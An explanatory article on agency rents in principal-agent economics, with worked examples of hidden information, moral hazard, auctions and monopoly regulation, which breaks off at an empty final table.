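# Agency rents in principal-agent models and how they are measured

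## What is an agency rent?

A principal-agent relationship arises when a principal delegates a task to an agent, as when a homeowner hires a roofer or shareholders appoint a manager. The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal does and wants something slightly different from it, so the principal tends to get less than the full value of the job. Some of the difference goes to the agent as an agency rent, which is the agent's expected gain from the relationship beyond the least the agent would have accepted. The agent gets this rent because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows or does. Economists use the word "rent" for any payment above what it takes to get someone to supply a service.

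Ross set out the agency problem in general terms in *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973). A principal chooses a fee schedule, knowing that the agent will respond with whatever act suits the agent best and that the fee must leave the agent some minimum expected utility. Mitnick, in *Papers on the Theory of Agency*, maintains that he originated the theory independently, in a version about institutions that he presented to political scientists the same year. Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) shifted the focus from designing the best fee to what agency costs a company and who bears that cost. Its epigraph is from Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that company directors, managing other people's money, would never watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own.

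### The parts of the problem

An agency problem requires both different aims and private information. Laffont and Martimort (2001) point out in *The Theory of Incentives I* that a principal who knew everything could write a contract that controlled even a completely selfish agent. Private information comes in two kinds.

Hidden information, which economists used to call adverse selection, is something the agent knows and the principal does not. For example, only the tenant farmer sees exactly what the weather did to the landlord's field, and only the advocate knows how hard the client's case is. Hidden action, or moral hazard, is something the agent does out of the principal's sight. Examples in the textbook chapter *Principals and Agents* include employees who browse the web at work and garages that fit used parts and bill for new ones.

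A contract is a promise of payment that a court can enforce, so the payment can depend only on things the court can check. A homeowner can promise the roofer a bonus if the roof stays dry all winter, but she cannot usefully promise one for "taking care", because nobody could prove afterwards whether he did. In the standard models, the principal makes the agent a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

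Whether the roofer accepts depends on his outside option, which is what he would get without a deal. If he could earn 300 that day on a neighbour's house, he will turn down an offer worth 280 to him after his costs. The participation constraint is the requirement that he do at least as well by accepting as by refusing.

An offer must also be incentive compatible, meaning that once the agent has accepted it, he does best by reporting truthfully or by taking the action the principal wants. Suppose the homeowner offers one price for a sound roof and a higher price for a rotten one, and lets the roofer tell her which she has. He will always say it is rotten, so the offer is not incentive compatible. Neither is a flat hourly wage if she wants the job done quickly.

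The first best is the best outcome possible if the principal could see everything. In Laffont and Martimort's model, she then pays the agent exactly his cost, and he accepts but makes no profit beyond his outside option. Delegating costs her no more than doing the work herself would if her costs were the same as his. The second best is the best outcome possible given what she cannot see. A motor insurer that could watch every driver would cover all of any damage. Real insurers make the driver pay the first few hundred because full cover would make some drivers careless. This exposes the driver to a risk that the insurer could bear more cheaply. The second best is worse than the first, but it need not involve a mistake. Laffont and Martimort note that a benevolent policy-maker who lacked the same information could not make the arrangement more efficient.

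### The rent and the principal's loss

With these terms the definition is short. If $u$ is the agent's utility from the contract, after his effort and costs, and $u_0$ is the utility of his outside option, then the agency rent is

$$R = E[u] - u_0,$$

where $E$ stands for the expected value, the average over everything that might happen. Laffont and Martimort set the outside option to zero, so an agent who receives a payment $t$ for producing $q$ units at a cost of $\theta$ each has a rent of $t - \theta q$. The rent can be positive because a low-cost agent can pass for a high-cost one, or because the principal has to reward good results and has no way to charge the agent for bad ones.

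The principal's side needs a second quantity. Call $W^*$ the joint surplus in the first best, meaning the value of the job to the principal less the agent's cost, with his outside option counted in the cost. Call $W$ the joint surplus that the actual contract produces. The agent takes $R$ of it and the principal keeps $W - R$. In the first best she would have kept all of $W^*$, so her shortfall is

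$$W^* - (W - R) = R + (W^* - W).$$

The left side is the agency loss, and the right side is the agency rent plus the efficiency loss, which is value that neither party receives. In Laffont and Martimort's model, the principal maximises the expected social value of the trade minus the agent's expected rent, and she is willing to give up some social value to reduce that rent.

Suppose a job is worth 100 to the principal if the agent does it perfectly, and it costs the agent 60, including his outside option. The first-best surplus is 40. If the agent receives 75 and delivers work worth 90 at the same cost of 60, his rent is 15. The joint surplus is then 30, so the efficiency loss is 10. The principal keeps 15 instead of the 40 she could have had, so her agency loss is 25.

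The same loss of 25 can come about in quite different ways:

| What happens | Value delivered | Agent's cost | Pay | Agency rent | Efficiency loss | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 90 | 60 | 75 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| The agent saves himself some effort | 90 | 55 | 75 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Perfect work at a high price | 100 | 60 | 85 | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Poor work at a price that only covers cost | 75 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 25 | 15 |

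The first two rows look identical in the principal's books because she paid 75 and got 90 in both. They differ in the agent's true cost, which she often cannot see.

Agency rents measure the cost of failure for the principal only in the third row, where the efficiency loss is zero, though some writers describe them this way in general. In the fourth row, the agent gains nothing from the arrangement, but the principal still loses 25. Laffont and Martimort find a similar result when the agent dislikes risk and pay has to depend on results. The best contract leaves him exactly as well off as his outside option, so his expected rent is zero, but the principal still bears a loss because she pays extra to compensate him for the risk. (They call that loss an "agency cost", a phrase that has several meanings in this literature.) A principal could always reduce rents to zero by cancelling the job,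 but in the example this would raise her agency loss from 25 to 40.

An outside observer can use the agent's expected rent to bound the principal's expected benefit from optimal incentives. Garrett (2021), in *Payoff implications of incentive contracting*, derives tight bounds on this benefit across the feasible values of the rent, for an analyst who does not know how the agent responds to incentives. Finding the exact benefit takes more information.

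### Gains that look like agency rents

The rent is most easily confused with the wage. In the worked example, the agent receives 75 and the rent is 15. A surgeon on a high salary earns no rent if she could immediately move to an equally good post at another hospital. A night watchman on a low wage may earn a substantial rent if his employer pays extra to give him a reason to stay awake and his next-best job is much worse.

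Monopoly rent is harder to distinguish from agency rent because it is also a gain above the outside option. Suppose a valley has only one roofer, and the homeowner knows his costs and watches him lay every tile. He can still charge 80 for a job that costs him 60, because she has nobody else to hire. An agency rent, by contrast, disappears when the principal has full information. It also doesn't depend on the agent's bargaining power. In Laffont and Martimort's model, the principal has all the bargaining power, and a low-cost agent still earns a rent. The two kinds of rent are easy to confuse because competition affects both. Laffont and Martimort describe auctions as a way for principals to use rivalry among agents to reduce information rents, which are the agency rents that come from hidden information.

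A single payment can include both monopoly rent and agency rent. The identity above does not cover this case, because it assumes that the principal would keep the whole surplus in the first best. If the roofer's local monopoly would have earned him 10 of the 40 even with full information, the principal's full-information payoff would have been 30. She now keeps 15, so hidden information has cost her 15, not the 25 calculated from the simple identity. Of the roofer's gain of 15, 10 is monopoly rent and 5 is agency rent. The efficiency loss is still 10.

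A quasi-rent is a return on money already sunk. Suppose 20 of the agent's cost of 60 is for a tool that fits only this principal's roof and has no resale value. Before buying it, he needs 60 to take the job. Once he owns it, he would continue for anything above 40. If he is paid 75, his agency rent is 15, the excess over the 60 he needed to accept. An observer who measured the rent after he bought the tool might put it at 35, but 20 of that only repays him for the tool, which he would not have bought without expecting to be repaid.

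Jensen and Meckling's "agency costs", probably the best-known phrase in the field, are the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on bonding, and a residual loss. Monitoring includes budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as watching the agent. Bonding guarantees that the agent will not harm the principal, or that she will be compensated if he does, as when the roofer buys an insured guarantee for his work. The residual loss is the drop in the principal's welfare that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from the ones that would suit her best. None of these is the agent's rent. Monitoring and bonding use up resources that nobody would need to spend in the first best, so they are efficiency losses. The residual loss can include both waste and a transfer to the agent.

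Jensen and Meckling's main example shows how much agency cost can differ from the principal's loss. An owner who manages his own firm pays the full price of every comfort he buys with its money. If he sells some shares and keeps 95 percent, a dollar spent on thicker carpets costs him only 95 cents, so he buys more carpet. The more shares he sells, the stronger this incentive becomes. In an illustrative case, the firm is worth 100 under its sole owner, and everybody expects its value to fall to 90 once he sells 40 percent. Buyers will therefore pay 36 for their shares instead of 40. His remaining shares are worth 54, so his total wealth is 90 and he bears the whole decline of 10. If the extra comforts are worth 7 to him, he is 3 worse off, and he will sell only if he has a use for the cash that makes up for that loss.

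Here the agency cost is 10, the agent bears all of it, and the outside shareholders, who are the principals, get shares worth what they paid. The identity does not fit this case, because investors who buy at a fair market price would not have collected the surplus in the first best either. The agent bears the whole cost only because the buyers foresaw the change in his behaviour. If they had expected no change and paid 40 for shares worth 36, they would have lost 4 and he would have gained 4.

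### When to count the rent

An agency rent is defined as an expected gain, so it depends on what one knows when forming the expectation. The same contract can therefore have different rents at different dates.

Suppose re-tiling a roof will cost a roofer either 50 or 70, with equal probability, and he learns which by climbing up to look. The homeowner wants the job done in either case. If they sign a contract after only he has looked, she must offer 70, because a roofer with an easy roof can claim it is a hard one. His rent is then 20 if the roof is easy and zero if it is hard. Before he looks, his expected rent is 10.

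If the principal and agent instead sign before he inspects the roof, at a fixed price of 60 that binds him whatever he finds, his expected rent at signing is zero. Afterwards he either gains 10 or loses 10. Laffont and Martimort show that when the agent does not mind risk, such a contract achieves the first best at no extra cost to the principal, but it needs a court that will enforce the contract even when the agent loses money. If he can walk away after discovering that the roof is hard, she has to offer 70 again.

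When pay depends on results, the agent's rent is the gain he expects before the result is known. Suppose careful work costs the roofer 10 in effort and keeps the roof dry in three winters out of four, and that he receives 20 if it stays dry and nothing if it leaks. If he takes care, his expected pay is 15, so his rent is 5. By spring, he has either gained 10 or lost 10. An economist who sees only these outcomes has to average them over many roofers to estimate the rent, and will overestimate it if the unlucky ones have gone out of business and are missing from the data.

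## Why does private information earn the agent a rent?

A low-cost agent can pretend to have high costs, so the principal has to pay him at least as much for being honest as he would gain by pretending. His information rent depends on how much work she would give a high-cost agent, because that is the agent he would pretend to be. Laffont and Martimort derive the rent in a model with one principal, one agent and two possible costs.

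### Two possible costs

In a simple example, a baker orders flour from a miller. To her, $q$ tonnes are worth $10q - q^2/2$, so each extra tonne is worth less than the one before. The miller's cost per tonne is either 2 or 4, with equal probability. He knows his cost when she makes her offer, but she knows only the odds. If they make no deal, both get nothing.

If the buyer knew the miller's cost, she would keep ordering until one more tonne was worth only what it cost him to mill. An extra tonne is worth $10 - q$ to her, so she would order 8 tonnes from a low-cost miller and 6 from a high-cost one. She would pay his exact cost, which is 16 for the 8 tonnes or 24 for the 6. The surplus would be 32 with a low-cost miller and 18 with a high-cost one, or 25 on average, and she would keep all of it.

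Now suppose the baker can't see the miller's cost, so she offers both deals and lets him choose. A high-cost miller takes 24 for 6 tonnes and breaks even. A low-cost miller would break even on the deal meant for him, but he can mill 6 tonnes for 12, so he takes the high-cost miller's deal instead and makes a profit of 12. The baker pays 24 for 6 tonnes in both cases, and her gain is 18.

To do better, she needs a pair of deals that the miller will sort himself into. Economists call whatever the agent privately knows about himself his type. Let $\theta_L$ and $\theta_H$ be the low and high unit costs, and let the principal offer a payment $t_L$ for an output $q_L$, intended for the low-cost type, and $t_H$ for $q_H$, intended for the high-cost type. The deals have to satisfy two incentive constraints and two participation constraints:

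- The low-cost agent prefers his own deal: $t_L - \theta_L q_L \ge t_H - \theta_L q_H$.
- The high-cost agent prefers his own deal: $t_H - \theta_H q_H \ge t_L - \theta_H q_L$.
- The low-cost agent accepts: $t_L - \theta_L q_L \ge 0$.
- The high-cost agent accepts: $t_H - \theta_H q_H \ge 0$.

Only two of these bind, in the sense that they hold with equality and cost the principal something. To find them, rewrite what a low-cost agent gets by posing as a high-cost one:

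$$t_H - \theta_L q_H = (t_H - \theta_H q_H) + (\theta_H - \theta_L)\,q_H.$$

The term in brackets is the high-cost agent's profit, which can't be negative because he would then refuse the contract. A low-cost agent can therefore get at least $(\theta_H - \theta_L)q_H$ by pretending to have high costs, so any contract that keeps him honest also satisfies his participation constraint.

The high-cost agent's participation constraint binds. If he were making a profit, the principal could lower both payments by the same small amount without changing either type's choice. The low-cost agent's incentive constraint also binds, since otherwise the principal could lower $t_L$ alone. The remaining constraint, that the high-cost agent must not gain by posing as a low-cost one, then holds as long as $q_L$ is at least as large as $q_H$, because the extra payment for a larger order would cover only a low-cost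 agent's extra costs.

The high-cost agent therefore earns no rent, and the low-cost agent earns

$$R_L = (\theta_H - \theta_L)\,q_H.$$

This is the cost difference times the output of the *high-cost* agent. The low-cost agent's own output does not appear in the formula.

### Why the principal cuts output

If the baker kept the efficient quantities of 8 and 6 tonnes, the low-cost miller's rent would be $2 \times 6 = 12$, so she would pay him 28 instead of 16. The expected rent would be 6, leaving her 19 of the 25.

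She can do better by ordering less from a high-cost miller. The sixth tonne is barely worth its cost, so she loses little by dropping it, and every tonne she cuts from that order reduces the low-cost miller's rent by 2. The table shows what happens as she cuts further, with the low-cost miller's order fixed at 8 tonnes.

| Tonnes ordered from a high-cost miller | Expected rent | Expected efficiency loss | Baker keeps |
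|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 19 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 19.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 19.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 16 |

Each tonne saves her the same amount of expected rent, but the harm grows because the later tonnes she gives up are the more valuable ones. She stops at 4. In general, if $S(q)$ is the value of the output to the principal and $\nu$ is the probability of low cost, she chooses the outputs to maximise

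$$\nu\,[S(q_L) - \theta_L q_L] + (1-\nu)\,[S(q_H) - \theta_H q_H] - \nu\,(\theta_H - \theta_L)\,q_H.$$

The first two terms are the expected surplus and the last is the expected rent. Setting the derivative with respect to $q_H$ to zero gives

$$S'(q_H) = \theta_H + \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}(\theta_H - \theta_L).$$

In the cost example this becomes $10 - q_H = 4 + 2$, so $q_H = 4$. The baker offers 24 for 8 tonnes or 16 for 4. A low-cost miller earns a rent of 8 on either deal, so an extra penny on the larger order would make him choose it. The average rent over the two types is 4. Adding an efficiency loss of 1 gives an agency loss of 5.

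The principal has no reason to distort the low-cost miller's order, because changing it would not affect the rent. Laffont and Martimort show the same pattern in many other markets. When a seller does not know how keen her customers are, the keen ones earn the rent, because they could pretend to be less keen. She sells them the efficient quality and lowers the basic version below its efficient quality so that they won't choose it. A lender who can't tell which firms are productive gives the less productive ones smaller loans than would be efficient.

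In the last row of the table, the baker offers only 16 for 8 tonnes, and a high-cost miller refuses. She pays no rent but gets no flour half the time. Excluding the high-cost type is a poor policy at even odds, but it becomes the best one once the probability of low cost reaches three quarters, where the formula for $q_H$ gives zero. The high-cost type is then so rare that the expected gain from buying from it would not exceed the expected rent she would have to pay the low-cost type.

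A better outside option can also lead the baker to exclude high-cost millers. If either type of miller could earn more than 8 elsewhere, she would do better to deal only with low-cost millers, even if the two types were equally likely. At exactly 8, she would be indifferent between keeping and excluding high-cost millers, although a high-cost miller's flour would still create a surplus of 10 beyond what he could earn elsewhere. Laffont and Martimort show that a principal never excludes anyone if the first units of output are valuable enough, but this result holds only when the outside option is zero and there are no fixed costs.

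All of this assumes that the baker can commit to her offer. Once a miller has agreed to sell 4 tonnes for 16, she knows that his cost is 4 per tonne, and both could gain if she ordered 2 more tonnes, which are worth 10 to her and cost him 8. But a low-cost miller who expected the second order would take the small deal first and wait. He would sell 6 tonnes for 24, for a profit of 12 instead of 8. The baker also has to resist cutting the pay of a miller who has just revealed that his costs are low, or he will not reveal it. For the same reason, he would pay up to 8 to keep a supervisor quiet about his costs. The problem of the second order is smaller when the miller delivers the quantity he has chosen and the relationship ends there.

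### The revelation principle

The baker cannot get more than 20 by replacing the two deals with something more elaborate, such as a questionnaire about the mill, several rounds of haggling or a longer list of options. This follows from the revelation principle: a principal who can achieve an outcome with any contract can also achieve it with one that asks the agent for his type and makes it best for him to answer truthfully.

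To prove this, suppose that under some scheme a low-cost miller does best by sending message A and a high-cost miller by sending message B. The baker could instead ask the miller his cost, and promise the outcome of A if he answers 2 and the outcome of B if he answers 4. If a low-cost miller could gain by answering 4, he could also have gained by sending B under the original scheme, but A was his best message. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, proves the result for a seller facing many bidders, and remarks that a bidder who gained by lying to the seller could have gained by "lying to himself" under the original scheme.

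This means that with two types, the principal only has to compare pairs of deals that satisfy the four constraints, even though contracts can be arbitrarily complicated. The best pair gives the baker 20, so no contract can give her more.

Under the revelation principle, the truthful contract pays each type exactly what he would have earned under the elaborate one, including his rent, so the principal still has to pay for honesty. In practice, the principal doesn't have to ask about costs, since the baker's two deals also work as a price list. Several economists proved versions of the principle during the 1970s. Laffont and Martimort trace its name to a 1982 paper, though Myerson was already using the name in 1981.

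### Many possible costs

In most of the literature, the cost can take any value from $\underline{\theta}$ to $\bar{\theta}$. Let $F(\theta)$ be the probability that the cost is $\theta$ or less, and $f(\theta)$ the density of the cost. Laffont and Martimort trace the differentiable method for solving this case to Mirrlees's 1971 work on income tax.

The agent's most tempting lie is now a small one. A miller whose cost is 3.00 can claim 3.01 and gain about 0.01 on every tonne that the baker orders from a 3.01 miller. To keep him honest, she has to leave him that much more than she leaves the 3.01 miller, who in turn has to get a little more than the 3.02 miller, and so on up to the highest cost, where the rent is zero. Adding up these small steps gives the rent of an agent with cost $\theta$:

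$$R(\theta) = \int_{\theta}^{\bar{\theta}} q(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

An agent's rent is the sum of the outputs of all less efficient types, each multiplied by the small difference in cost between neighboring types. With only two types, the efficient agent's rent is $(\theta_H - \theta_L)q_H$.

An extra tonne for a type with cost $\theta$ therefore raises the rent of every type with a lower cost. The probability of meeting one of those is $F(\theta)$, while the density of agents who actually mill the extra tonne is $f(\theta)$. The principal sets output so that

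$$S'(q(\theta)) = \theta + \frac{F(\theta)}{f(\theta)}.$$

The right-hand side is the virtual cost, which is the agent's true cost plus the rent the principal must pay to others because of his output. The principal behaves like a fully informed buyer who faces this virtual cost. In the two-type example, the high-cost miller's true cost is 4 and his virtual cost is 6. The low-cost miller's virtual cost equals his true cost, because there is no more efficient miller who could pose as him.

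Suppose the miller's cost $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 4. His virtual cost is then $2\theta - 2$, and the baker orders $12 - 2\theta$ tonnes. The most efficient miller produces 8 tonnes, as in the first best, and the least efficient produces 4. A miller with a cost of 3 earns a rent of 5, and the most efficient one earns 12. The expected first-best surplus is about 24.7, of which the miller gets about 5.3 as rent and about 0.7 is lost to inefficiency. The baker can get this result without asking the miller his cost if she offers to pay $6q - q^2/4 - 4$ for any quantity $q$ between 4 and 8 tonnes and lets him choose.

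The formula for virtual cost works without adjustment as long as $F/f$ does not fall as costs rise. Otherwise it may assign a larger order to a less efficient agent. That would give some agents a reason to misreport their costs, so the principal has to give a whole group of neighbouring types the same deal. The conflict is stronger when high-cost agents do better work. If high-cost millers produced much finer flour, the baker might want to buy more from them than from low-cost ones. But a deal with a larger order that covers a high-cost miller's costs will always attract a low-cost miller as well. Laffont and Martimort show that the baker may then have to offer every miller the same deal and make no use of what the miller knows.

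Myerson's paper applies the same reasoning to auctions, where the seller is the principal and the bidders know what the object is worth to them. A bidder's rent is again an integral, with his probability of winning in place of output. If $Q(s)$ is the probability that a bidder who values the object at $s$ wins it, and the lowest type earns nothing, then a bidder with value $v$ expects to gain the integral of $Q(s)$ over all values up to $v$. The revenue-equivalence theorem follows because the payment rules do not appear in this formula. If two auctions always give the object to the same bidder and leave the lowest type with the same gain, they give every bidder the same expected rent and the seller the same expected revenue.

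Suppose two bidders have independent values, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays his own bid, each bids half his value. A bidder with a value of 80 wins four times out of five and gains 40 when he does, so he expects to gain 32. If the winner instead pays the loser's bid, each bids his full value. The bidder with a value of 80 still wins four times out of five and pays 40 on average when he wins, so he again expects to gain 32. Because bids depend on private values, economists also use suppliers' bids to estimate their costs.

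### The regulated monopolist

In Baron and Myerson's *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), the principal is a regulator. She sets a price and a subsidy that depend on the cost the firm reports, and she must set them so that the firm does not make a loss and has no reason to misreport its cost. She values both consumers' welfare and the firm's profit, and Laffont and Martimort's version gives profit a weight $\alpha$ smaller than one.

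If the baker's numbers describe a whole market, the regulator charges consumers 2 when the firm has low costs and $4 + 2(1-\alpha)$ when it has high costs, where $\alpha$ is the weight she puts on profit relative to consumer surplus. A regulator who cares only about consumers sets the second price at 6, above the cost of 4, to reduce the rent of a low-cost firm. If she values profit half as much as consumer surplus, the price is 5 and the low-cost firm's rent is 10. As $\alpha$ approaches one, the price approaches cost and the rent approaches 12. A rent is a transfer, so a regulator who valued profit and consumer surplus equally would have no reason to sacrifice output to reduce it.

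To use this policy, the regulator must be able to pay the firm out of public money, which many regulators cannot do. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, find conditions under which a price cap is the best policy without such payments. The optimal cap can be low enough to drive the highest-cost firms out of the market. The regulator also needs to know the distribution of costs, since virtual cost depends on it. Guo and Shmaya (2025) drop this assumption and look for a policy that performs reasonably well whatever the firm's circumstances.

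The rent also depends on what the firm knows. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Demand* (1988) considers a firm that has private knowledge of demand. If the firm's marginal cost rises with output, the regulator can get it to use this knowledge entirely in the public interest. If marginal cost falls with output, she gets no benefit from the firm's knowledge, and her best option is to set a single price that does not vary with demand.

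### When the rent vanishes

Like the roofer who signs before he inspects the roof, a miller who signs before he learns his cost need not earn any expected rent, provided he doesn't mind risk. The two participation constraints become one:

$$\nu R_L + (1-\nu) R_H \ge 0.$$

To get the efficient quantities, the baker must still leave the low-cost type better off than the high-cost type by $2 \times 6 = 12$. But she can now do this by paying 22 for 8 tonnes or 18 for 6, so that he gains 6 if his cost is low and loses 6 if it is high. She keeps the full 25. She could also sell him the business for 25 in advance and let him collect the full value of the flour. He would then choose the efficient quantity in his own interest, and she would bear no risk.

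If the agent can walk away from the loss of 6, or has no money to cover it, the principal is back to 20. If he dislikes risk, she has to pay him for bearing it, and Laffont and Martimort show that she reduces the amount she orders when his cost is high, to narrow the gap between his good and bad outcomes. The more he dislikes risk, the closer the contract comes to the one she would have offered if he had already known his cost.

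Outside evidence about the agent's cost can also eliminate the rent, even if he knows his cost before signing. Suppose the river turns the mill, so low water raises the miller's costs. A public gauge on the river indicates his cost correctly three times out of four. The baker orders the efficient quantities and pays exact costs, but she adds a bet to the high-cost deal. The miller wins 6 if the gauge indicates that his cost is high and loses 18 if it doesn't. An honest high-cost miller breaks even on the bet, since $\tfrac{3}{4}\times 6 = \tfrac{1}{4}\times 18$. A low-cost miller who lied would gain 12 on the flour but lose 12 on average on the bet. Since he gains nothing by lying, the baker doesn't have to pay him a rent and again keeps 25.

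With several agents, the principal does not need a gauge. If two mills stand on the same river, each miller's report is evidence about the other's cost. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) shows exactly when a seller can use what bidders know about each other to earn as much, on average, as if she knew every bidder's willingness to pay. She must be able to construct bets with the right properties, which is nearly always possible in simple models because even a slight correlation between bidders' willingness to pay is enough.

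Taken literally, this means that private information should hardly ever earn a rent when agents have something in common. Obara (2019) points out that we never see principals extract everything, and that real contracts and auctions are usually simple. The river example suggests several reasons for this.

One obstacle to full extraction is the size of the bets. With a gauge that is right three times out of four, an honest miller receives 6 for flour that cost him 24 when it is wrong. If the gauge were right only 51 percent of the time, he would have to win 294 or lose 306 on an order worth 42 to the baker. Few suppliers could pay such a loss, and fewer would accept the risk. *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante 2003) credits Robert with showing that full extraction fails if bidders dislike risk or have limited liability.

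The baker also needs to know exactly how reliable the evidence is. If she thinks the gauge is right 75 percent of the time but the true figure is 70, an honest high-cost miller expects to lose 1.2 on the bet and refuses the deal.

Collusion is also a problem when the evidence comes from other agents. Suppose the baker offers the same bet to two millers and uses each one's report, instead of the gauge, to settle the other's bet. If both have low costs and agree to report high ones, each report confirms the other. Each miller then gains 12 on the flour and wins 6 on the bet, which is more than either could make in the simple model without bets.

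A deeper objection is that the bet works only because low-cost and high-cost millers expect different readings from the gauge. If they had the same expectations, they would value every bet equally, so no bet could deter one without deterring the other. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, show that full extraction looks typical only because earlier models restricted the beliefs agents could hold. Full extraction is typically impossible if any mixture of two admissible sets of beliefs is also admissible and, in at least one admissible set, an agent's beliefs about others do not reveal his own preferences.

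## When does hidden effort earn a rent, and when does it not?

The low-cost miller earns a rent because he knows his cost before the baker makes her offer. But when an agent who can hide his effort signs, he knows nothing that the principal doesn't, and she can work out how he will behave under any contract. In the standard models, he earns a rent only if she cannot make him pay enough when the results are bad.

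Suppose the owner of an orchard hires a grower to look after the trees in spring. If the grower takes care, the crop comes in with probability 0.8. If he doesn't, the probability is 0.4, because in good weather even neglected trees can produce a crop. Care costs him 10 in effort. A good crop is worth 100 to the owner and a failed one is worth nothing. The grower has no other work, so his outside option is zero. A court can verify whether the crop came in, but not whether the grower took care.

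Care raises the expected value of the crop from 40 to 80, so the first-best surplus is 80 less the effort cost of 10, or 70. If the owner could watch the grower, she would pay him 10 for taking care and keep the 70. If she promises him a flat 10 without watching, he will take the money and neglect the trees. His pay therefore has to depend on the crop. Let $w$ be his pay for a good crop and $f$ his pay for a failed one, where a negative $f$ means that he pays her. If $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the probabilities of a good crop with and without care, and $c$ is the cost of care, he takes care if

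$$p_H w + (1-p_H) f - c \ge p_L w + (1-p_L) f, \quad\text{or}\quad w - f \ge \frac{c}{p_H - p_L}.$$

The gap between the two payments must be at least 25. The cost of this gap to the owner depends on how much money the grower has and how much he dislikes risk.

### A grower who can bear losses

If the grower is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about his average gain, the owner can pay him 15 for a good crop and charge him 10 for a failed one. He expects to receive $0.8 \times 15 - 0.2 \times 10 = 10$, which exactly covers his effort. His rent is zero, she keeps the full 70, and there is no agency loss.

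She could also sell him the season's crop in advance for 70, much as the baker could sell the miller her business. Laffont and Martimort describe both kinds of contract and conclude that hidden effort costs the principal nothing when the agent is risk-neutral and can bear the losses. After a frost, however, the sale would make him lose the 70 he paid as well as his effort, whereas under the first contract he would owe only 10.

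### A grower who dislikes risk

A grower who dislikes risk would want extra pay for accepting a contract that might cost him money. Suppose the owner must pay him $u + \rho u^2/2$ to give him $u$ units of utility, where $\rho$ measures his dislike of risk. Each extra unit costs the owner more than the last, so giving the grower the same average utility costs more when his pay varies.

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.02 and care costs him 10 units of utility. If the owner could watch him, she would pay him a fixed 11 and keep 69. Since she can't, she has to make his utility 25 units higher after a good crop than after a failed one while keeping the average at 10, so he gets 15 units after a good crop and minus 10 after a failed one. To provide this, she pays him 17.25 for a good crop and charges him 9 for a failed one. Her average payment is 12, so she keeps 68.

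The agency loss of 1 is what the principal pays the grower for bearing risk, and his rent is still zero. If the contract left him better off than his outside option, she could lower his utility by the same amount after either kind of crop. He would still take care, because the difference in his utility between the two crops would not change. She would pay him less, so the participation constraint binds under her best contract.

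In Laffont and Martimort's version of this model, the agency loss is

$$\frac{\rho\, c^2\, p_H(1-p_H)}{2\,(p_H-p_L)^2}.$$

The loss increases rapidly as results become a less reliable guide to effort. If neglected trees bore fruit six times in ten instead of four, care would make half as much difference and the loss would be 4 instead of 1. Laffont and Martimort credit Holmström (1979) with showing that pay should depend on any signal that carries information about effort, and Gjesdal (1982) and Grossman and Hart (1983) with showing that statistically better information never makes effort more expensive to obtain. A grower like this one earns no rent, so better information reduces only the risk premium.

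The owner may also decide that care is not worth the premium. If a good crop were worth 29, care would add 11.6 to the crop's expected value. Care would cost her 11 if she could watch the grower, but it costs 12 when she can't. She would therefore let him neglect the trees, and some value would be lost even though he earned no rent.

The zero-rent result has an exception, because the argument for it assumes that the grower's dislike of effort is separate from his attitude to money. Laffont and Martimort show that if working hard makes an agent much more averse to risk, the principal may prefer to pay him more than he needs to accept the contract, because a better-off agent demands less compensation for risk. He then earns a rent even though she could legally charge him any amount.

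### A grower with no money

Now suppose the grower is risk-neutral again but has no money, so the owner can't charge him anything when the crop fails. This is the limited-liability case. She can create the gap only with a reward, so she pays nothing for a failed crop and 25 for a good one. In symbols, the success wage is $w = c/(p_H - p_L)$, and the grower's rent is

$$R = p_H w - c = \frac{p_H\,c}{p_H - p_L} - c = \frac{c\,p_L}{p_H - p_L}.$$

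He expects to be paid 20 for effort that costs him 10, so his rent is 10. The owner expects to keep $0.8 \times 75 = 60$ of the 70 she could have had. The trees get the care they need, so there is no efficiency loss and the agency loss of 10 is all rent.

The rent also equals $p_L w$, which is what a careless grower would expect to collect. Neglected trees bear fruit four times in ten, and the owner would pay him 25 each time for no work. The owner has to make careful work at least as attractive as neglect. If neglected trees never bore fruit, a good crop would prove that the grower had taken care, and his rent would be zero.

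When there are more than two possible results, the owner should reward only the one that is the strongest evidence of care. Suppose the crop can fail, be ordinary or be excellent. With care, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Without it, they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Care triples the chance of an excellent crop but raises the chance of an ordinary one by only two-thirds. The owner therefore pays 50 for an excellent crop and nothing for an ordinary one, which reduces the rent from 10 to 5. Laffont and Martimort compare her to an econometrician trying to infer effort from results.

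Real contracts are often cruder than this. Many landlords give a tenant farmer a fixed share of the harvest. If a bad crop were worth 20 and a good one 120, a quarter share would create the necessary gap of 25 between the tenant's pay for a good crop and a bad one, but he would also get 5 for a bad crop. His rent would be 15, compared with 10 if the landlord paid only for good crops. Laffont and Martimort note that a landlord could recover the difference by charging a fixed fee, if the tenant could pay it.

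Laffont and Martimort also consider a manager who is tempted by a private benefit, such as perks, rather than by idleness. He gets the benefit only if he chooses a bad project over a good one. If the benefit is worth 10 to him and the good and bad projects succeed with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, he needs the same success wage of 25 to choose the good one. But choosing it takes no effort, so his rent is the full 20 he expects to be paid.

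### When the owner stops asking for effort

To get the grower to take care, the owner must leave him a rent of 10, whatever the crop is worth. Suppose a good crop is worth 40 instead of 100. Care is still the first best, since it yields $0.8 \times 40 - 10 = 22$ and neglect yields 16. But if the owner pays 25 for a good crop, she keeps only $0.8 \times 15 = 12$. She does better to pay him nothing, let him neglect the trees, and keep 16. His rent is then zero and her agency loss is 6.

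| Value of a good crop | First-best surplus | Grower takes care? | Owner keeps | Agency rent | Efficiency loss | Agency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
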